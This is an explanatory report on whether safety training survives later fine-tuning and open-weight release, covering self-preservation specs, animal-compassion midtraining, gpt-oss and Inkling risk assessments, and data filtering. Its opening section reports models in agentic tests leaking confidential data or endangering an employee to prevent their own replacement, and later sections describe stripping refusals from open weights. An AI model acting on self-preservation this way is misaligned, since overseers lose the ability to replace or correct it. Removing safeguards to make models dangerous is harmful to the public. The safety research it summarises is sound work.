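The more serious test used the kind of scenario in which researchers measure blackmail. The model acted as an agent with access to a company's email and could prevent its own replacement, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools or threats.

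Training in two stages, on documents and on example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training runs. Fine-tuning only on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training only on the documents also left the rates much higher than using both stages did.

That comparison partly fills the gap in Cho's study, because the models without the documents still learned from conversations based on the same spec, so the documents clearly added something. Although the test took a new form, both it and the spec were about self-preservation, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of misconduct.

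The advantage also shrank as fine-tuning grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. When examples were few, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same result as it did without the documents. But when Qwen3-32B learned from many examples with written reasoning, it took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The researchers conclude that the method might not help after heavy reasoning training, which would fit OpenAI's results. Harder tests might still reveal a difference, since a score near zero cannot improve much.

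How the spec was written also affected the results. With a bare list of five rules, Qwen2.5-32B distorted its own safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced this to 2%, while a spec of the same length that added more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%. Explaining the rules may therefore be a better use of training text than adding more rules.

All of these results come from models tested right after the fine-tuning that taught them the spec. Li and colleagues report no unrelated training afterwards, so their results show that early documents can shape what a model learns next, but not how long it retains what it learned.

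### Compassion for animals, and how quickly it faded

The clearest loss comes from a study that did add unrelated training, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals as the value to study because ordinary safety training hardly mentions it, so any change would be easier to trace to their own data.

The researchers taught concern for animals to two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research summaries, in which concern for animals goes along with good results. They trained the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

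The ANIMA test has 26 questions. In one, a marine biologist wonders whether to take dozens of newly discovered creatures back to the laboratory. Another model judges, for example, whether the answer considers the animals' interests and suggests ways to reduce harm, and it gives refusals low scores.

| | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unrelated training | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
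| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

After 5,000 examples of later training (last row), models taught compassion through documents no longer scored better than models taught it through questions and answers. This does not show that the value was gone. Settling that would require an untreated copy with the same later training, which the comparison lacks. The scores in the second column even rise, perhaps because ordinary instruction data improve a model's answers in general. In a separate experiment, plain instruction training raised the base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

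The form of the data may not fully explain the original lead either, because the copy taught with documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other copy's 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say they compared two complete methods rather than two forms of the same data.

Another part of the study used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density that were made in the same way. The model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7% on ANIMA, and the control scored 44.8%. The animal-trained model also showed more compassion toward people, whom its documents never mentioned, and this difference was still significant after instruction training, so some of the effect can last. The paper is inconsistent on this point, claiming in its list of contributions that the gains survive fine-tuning but in its abstract that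 they need explicit protection.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the values they taught faded faster than those in *Alignment Pretraining* because they began with a finished assistant, whereas the other study began with base models. This is plausible, but in one of their experiments they started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and ordinary SFT still greatly reduced the models' compassion. The amount of text may matter more. *Alignment Pretraining* used at least 500 million tokens of documents and updated all the weights, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about a hundredth as much text and trained only a small LoRA add-on.

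### Which later training does the damage

The subject of the later training matters too. In a follow-up from the same group, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 3,000 documents about compassion for animals and then trained copies of it on different data. They used 5,000 examples for SFT and 1,500 for GRPO. On the 30 English questions of a newer version of ANIMA, the model scored 60.2% before this training. Afterwards the scores were:

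| Later training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

One question comes from a farmer who is thinking of culling wild horses. The copy trained with SFT on helpfulness data gave the methods, the permits and the cost per head. The copy trained on code also presented culling as effective, but it discussed fertility control, adoption and the difficulty of killing the animals humanely.

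Seawell and colleagues think training on helpfulness data interferes more than training on code because helpfulness tasks use the same parts of the model as moral judgment. This resembles the explanation for context confusion, in which training on one kind of question shifts the answers to similar ones. Code has less in common with moral judgment. The helpfulness data for SFT came from Dolly, which also weakened refusals in several experiments on fine-tuning with harmless data.

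The Dolly model may also have become worse at answering questions in general. Its score fell from 56% to 22% on ANIMA's control questions, which are about things that clearly cannot suffer. The study also had no third subject, such as mathematics, so one can't tell whether coding data are unusually mild or Dolly is unusually harmful. Because every copy was trained on the documents about compassion, the study measures how absolute scores changed but not how much of the advantage over a model not trained on them remained.

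The low scores after GRPO seem to contradict the finding that reinforcement learning preserves more than SFT does. The source of the rewards may explain the difference. Here they came from models trained on human preferences rather than from checks of whether an answer was correct, and rewarding what people like can push a model away from raising subjects they did not ask about. This explanation is uncertain, because reinforcement learning with a similar reward model did not reduce compassion in the group's earlier study. The coding and helpfulness runs also used different reward models, so the subject was not the only difference between them.

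Seawell and colleagues report a similar effect on a broader test of moral reasoning, where the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the Dolly model in English. But in a second run on the same 67 English questions, the gap was only 2.8 points and not significant. The effect on compassion for animals seems better supported because it also appeared in other languages, where the coding model scored 48.6% and the Dolly model 22.9%.

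### Starting from a finished model

Most people who download an open model get an assistant that has already been post-trained. They can't teach it anything before that stage, so they can't reproduce the strongest results in *Alignment Pretraining* unless the developer has also released the base model.

Adding documents late in a base model's training is affordable. The researchers estimate that fully training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about $35,000. At the same cost per token, the extra billion tokens at the end would have cost about $60, and the SFT stage of roughly 4 billion tokens about $250. The harder part is repeating the post-training afterward, which requires the original data. Anyone can do this with Olmo 3, because Ai2 published its post-training stages. Meta released Llama 3.1's base weights but not its post-training data, so a developer would end up with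 a different assistant from Meta's and would have to test its safety from the beginning.

Someone with only the finished model can still train it on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the immediate effect was large. Li and colleagues presumably also started from a finished model, Qwen3-32B, since Alibaba never released the base version, and harmful actions fell from 54% to 7%. Training on documents can therefore change a finished assistant's values, at least for a while, and it seems to work best when followed by training on examples of the desired behavior.

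Such values are unlikely to last as well as ones learned in pretraining, because the documents come last, after the model is finished. Later rounds of training can erode them like the effects of any other fine-tuning dataset. A few thousand ordinary instructions may remove most of the gain, as happened with compassion for animals. A developer who plans further updates would do well to keep the documents and mix some into each round, although none of these studies tested whether this would preserve the values.

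The developer should also give an untreated copy of the model the same later training as a control, which takes little compute for a small model trained with LoRA. The tests should include conversations in which a user pushes back and tasks in which the model can take actions, because the effects of early documents disappeared most often in those settings.

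## After release: Inkling, gpt-oss and changes the developer cannot control

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can train the model further. The developer can keep testing and repairing its own copy, but this does not change the copies that others already have.

### Old versions stay in use

Suppose that a developer releases a model θ₀ and a hospital fine-tunes it on its own data D:

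θ₁ = Train(θ₀, D)

A month later, the developer finds a dangerous fault and publishes a repaired version, θ₀′. The hospital gets the repair only if someone there notices the new release, runs Train(θ₀′, D) and tests the result. Staff who are happy with θ₁ have little reason to pay for this. For anyone who has built on the hospital's version, getting the repair takes at least one more step.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas, one of which is better ways to trace modified models. They point out that developers often can't tell who is using their models or for what.

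Some users want this permanence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says one benefit of open weights is that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that people depend on. A hospital that has spent months testing an open-weight model may prefer it to one that a company could suddenly replace.

People can also deliberately remove safety training from open weights, and versions without it circulate widely, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider modified versions as well as the model it has tested. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing a range of likely later variants and treats testing deliberately retrained versions as a necessary step before release. Casper and colleagues report that most technical reports on leading open models include no such tests, and the only exception they knew of was gpt-oss.

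### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept those versions private. The attacker they had in mind was skilled and had a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

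They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model did about as well as the gpt-oss version OpenAI planned to release. In cybersecurity, the retrained model did no better than o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed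 to its decision to publish the weights.

In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average. This makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring, since the model's distance from "High" depends on which test is used. OpenAI's conclusion about the other open models is better supported, because OpenAI did not retrain them for the comparison. Their worst cases are probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, so gpt-oss would add even less risk.

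METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR lists eight as implemented and another as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how far below them gpt-oss was.

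According to METR, OpenAI's threat model also did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. Such a company might unintentionally make the model more dangerous, and an attacker could then start from its version.

### Why the comparison goes out of date

A developer that asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available is using a rule like this:

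C(new model) ≤ C(best existing open model) + m

where C is a score for dangerous capability and m is the largest increase the developer considers small. If m is 2 points and each of ten releases in a row just passes, the best open model ends up 20 points more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels this way without any obvious jump. Preventing this requires a second condition, C(new model) ≤ H, where H is a fixed limit. Outsiders can check that condition only if the developer publishes H.

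Open models have improved considerably since gpt-oss. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

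One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI used different simulations from OpenAI's and counted partial progress, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent advance on gpt-oss is real.

A new model with the abilities of gpt-oss would therefore pass a comparison with existing open models more easily than gpt-oss did in 2025, and so would a considerably more dangerous model. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so its results do not show how the comparison in biology has changed.

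### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, released the weights of its first model, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, on 15 July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company stresses how easily customers can adapt Inkling and does not claim that it is the strongest model. The release is thus mainly meant to let other people train the model further.

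The company explained its decision two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026). Its own staff tested dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages, with text, images and audio. Four outside organizations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders.
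- FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested.

Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes test versions with their refusals suppressed, which show what the model could already do. OpenAI had gone further by also training gpt-oss to be more capable in the dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, but it published no figures from the study, so readers can't judge how close the result was.

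It did publish scores for the unmodified model and for Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter version released on 30 July. The table shows results on FORTRESS, which includes adversarial and harmless prompts. Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (open) | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small (open) | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% |
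| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling did better on the adversarial prompts than most of the open models in the company's comparisons, and its score on the harmless prompts was not unusually low. A business can use these scores to assess the model as released, but not to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

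Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, much as Olmo 3 did. Thinking Machines recommends putting a separate filter around the model and tells developers to run their own safety tests for each use, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the same advice. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves much of the safety work to companies that may have neither the staff nor the data for it. Inkling-Small will probably reach more of these companies, since a compressed version can run on a single Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs four.

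### Releasing a model in stages

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps. The company might first let a small group use the model through its servers, then give the general public monitored access, and release the weights later, if at all. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for tiered access rather than a choice between open and closed.

One intermediate step is hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines sells as Tinker. Because the company keeps the weights, it can monitor use and maintain safeguards. It could also rerun its safety tests on a customer's model after every round of training. This would be useful for continual post-training because nobody can require these tests of people who train downloaded weights.

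Thinking Machines did not release Inkling to the public in stages like these. The four testers had early access, but the company released the weights on the day it announced the model. It acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release, and says it will publish more detailed rules. Without such rules, a developer under commercial pressure could call almost any result good enough to proceed.

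### What defenders gain from open weights

Staged access delays some of the benefits of openness. Outsiders who have the weights can study why a model behaves as it does and change choices they disagree with, as Microsoft and Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues note that R1's release also allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. According to Thinking Machines, researchers only discovered how shallow many refusals are because they could examine open weights directly. Closed models presumably had the same weakness, but fewer people could have found it.

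Open models also have defensive uses. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of classifiers that check content against a written policy. A hospital or a security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier.

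Attackers get the same access, and a model that helps defenders find flaws can usually help attackers find them too. Thinking Machines treats the overall effect on security as uncertain, which seems right because it depends on how quickly organizations install patches as well as on the model. Giving defenders early access helps because they can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same tool.

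### Refusing to answer and never having learned

A model trained to refuse questions about a dangerous subject still has the knowledge to answer them, and anyone who removes the refusals can use that knowledge immediately. A model that never learned the subject would first have to be taught it, which takes data, expertise and computing power.

Developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, report that filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons and made that knowledge harder to restore. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it removed many harmless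 documents.

OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced this way. The two results do not contradict each other, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

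In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), challenged the idea that missing knowledge guarantees protection. They define recovery time as

τ = the smallest number of training steps t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

where L is the model's expected loss on the dangerous task and ε is the level at which an attack counts as successful. Filtering is useful if it makes τ large. They prove that no such guarantee can follow from a lack of information alone, by constructing a simple model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in one step. What a model knows at release does not determine how fast it can learn, much as two people who have never studied a subject may need very different amounts of time to master it.

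They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models under conditions that left each model's behavior at release unchanged. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on biology questions not used in the retraining.

| Conditions | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| Changed | 54.0% | 42.7% |

The filtered model's advantage of about 15 points disappeared and even reversed when the researchers changed the conditions for both models. They write that the original results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were represented. That overstates the finding, because the reversal depended on making the unfiltered model slower to learn, which an attacker would have no reason to do. When each model is tested under the conditions best for an attacker, the filtered one still scores 6 points lower on these questions, though with only three runs that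 gap could be chance. On the questions used in retraining, the two models were about equally accurate. The test also covered only one small amount of retraining. Filtering may still slow an attacker down, but by less than the earlier results suggested.

Defenses added in post-training look even weaker. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for tamper resistance, found that current defenses were largely unsuccessful. Post-trained models were not consistently harder to tamper with than base models, since the difference went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

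Thinking Machines is studying whether data filtering or post-training can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It calls this an open question because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. The separation seems most plausible for specialized knowledge, such as how to produce a particular pathogen. It is much harder in cybersecurity, where attack and defense use the same skills, and Casper and colleagues list this among unsolved problems.

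### Who trains last

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety work has so far had a "last-mover advantage". Developers have been able to teach a model everything else first, then train it to behave well and test the finished product. An AI agent that keeps learning on the job would remove this advantage. Its new training would reward success at the job, whether or not that encouraged honesty. Tests run before release would go out of date, as Stephanie Chan also argues. The agent could also learn material that its developer had filtered out.

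The essay is mainly about future agents, but open models have already lost much of this advantage because anyone can fine-tune them. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data is enough to weaken some refusals.

In a simple example from Rosati and colleagues, a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. One harmful training example pulls it toward +1 or −1, and every later safe example pulls it back toward 0. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, the weight is ±0.1 after the harmful example and about ±0.012 after 20 safe ones. The harmful example now hardly affects the output, but the weight's sign still shows which way it pulled. Safe training at the end has hidden what the model learned without erasing it, and someone else can train the model again.

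The argument is less convincing when the person who trains next is honest. A medical software company, for example, might update an open model every three months with new clinical data, then repeat the safety training and rerun its tests. Because the company trains last, it has the advantage that the original developer gave up. This could work, since models that have lost their refusals relearn them faster than they first learned them, and Microsoft repeated both training and testing with Phi-3. The essay suggests a small amount of daily character training for agents that keep learning, and notes that developers could quickly correct faults they discover in use. But it also says that a method that is good at teaching new skills may not be as good at teaching values.

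So the original developer does not control the last round of training, but that round can still be safety training. The outcome depends on everyone who trains the model after release. As an illustration, suppose that five companies retrain a model in turn and that each has an 80% chance of doing the safety work properly. If one good round of safety training can fully restore a lost safety property, only the last company matters, and the chance of a good result is 80%. If a lost property cannot be restored, all five companies have to preserve it, and the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

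Refusals of plainly harmful requests are probably closer to the first case, because public tests and safety data exist for them. Behavior under user pressure or in agentic tasks may be closer to the second if later companies don't know that the developer trained it or have no test to detect its loss. Developers can help by publishing their safety data and some of their tests with the weights, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. An honest company could then check for the same properties after each of its own updates, but someone who wants a dangerous model will skip those checks.
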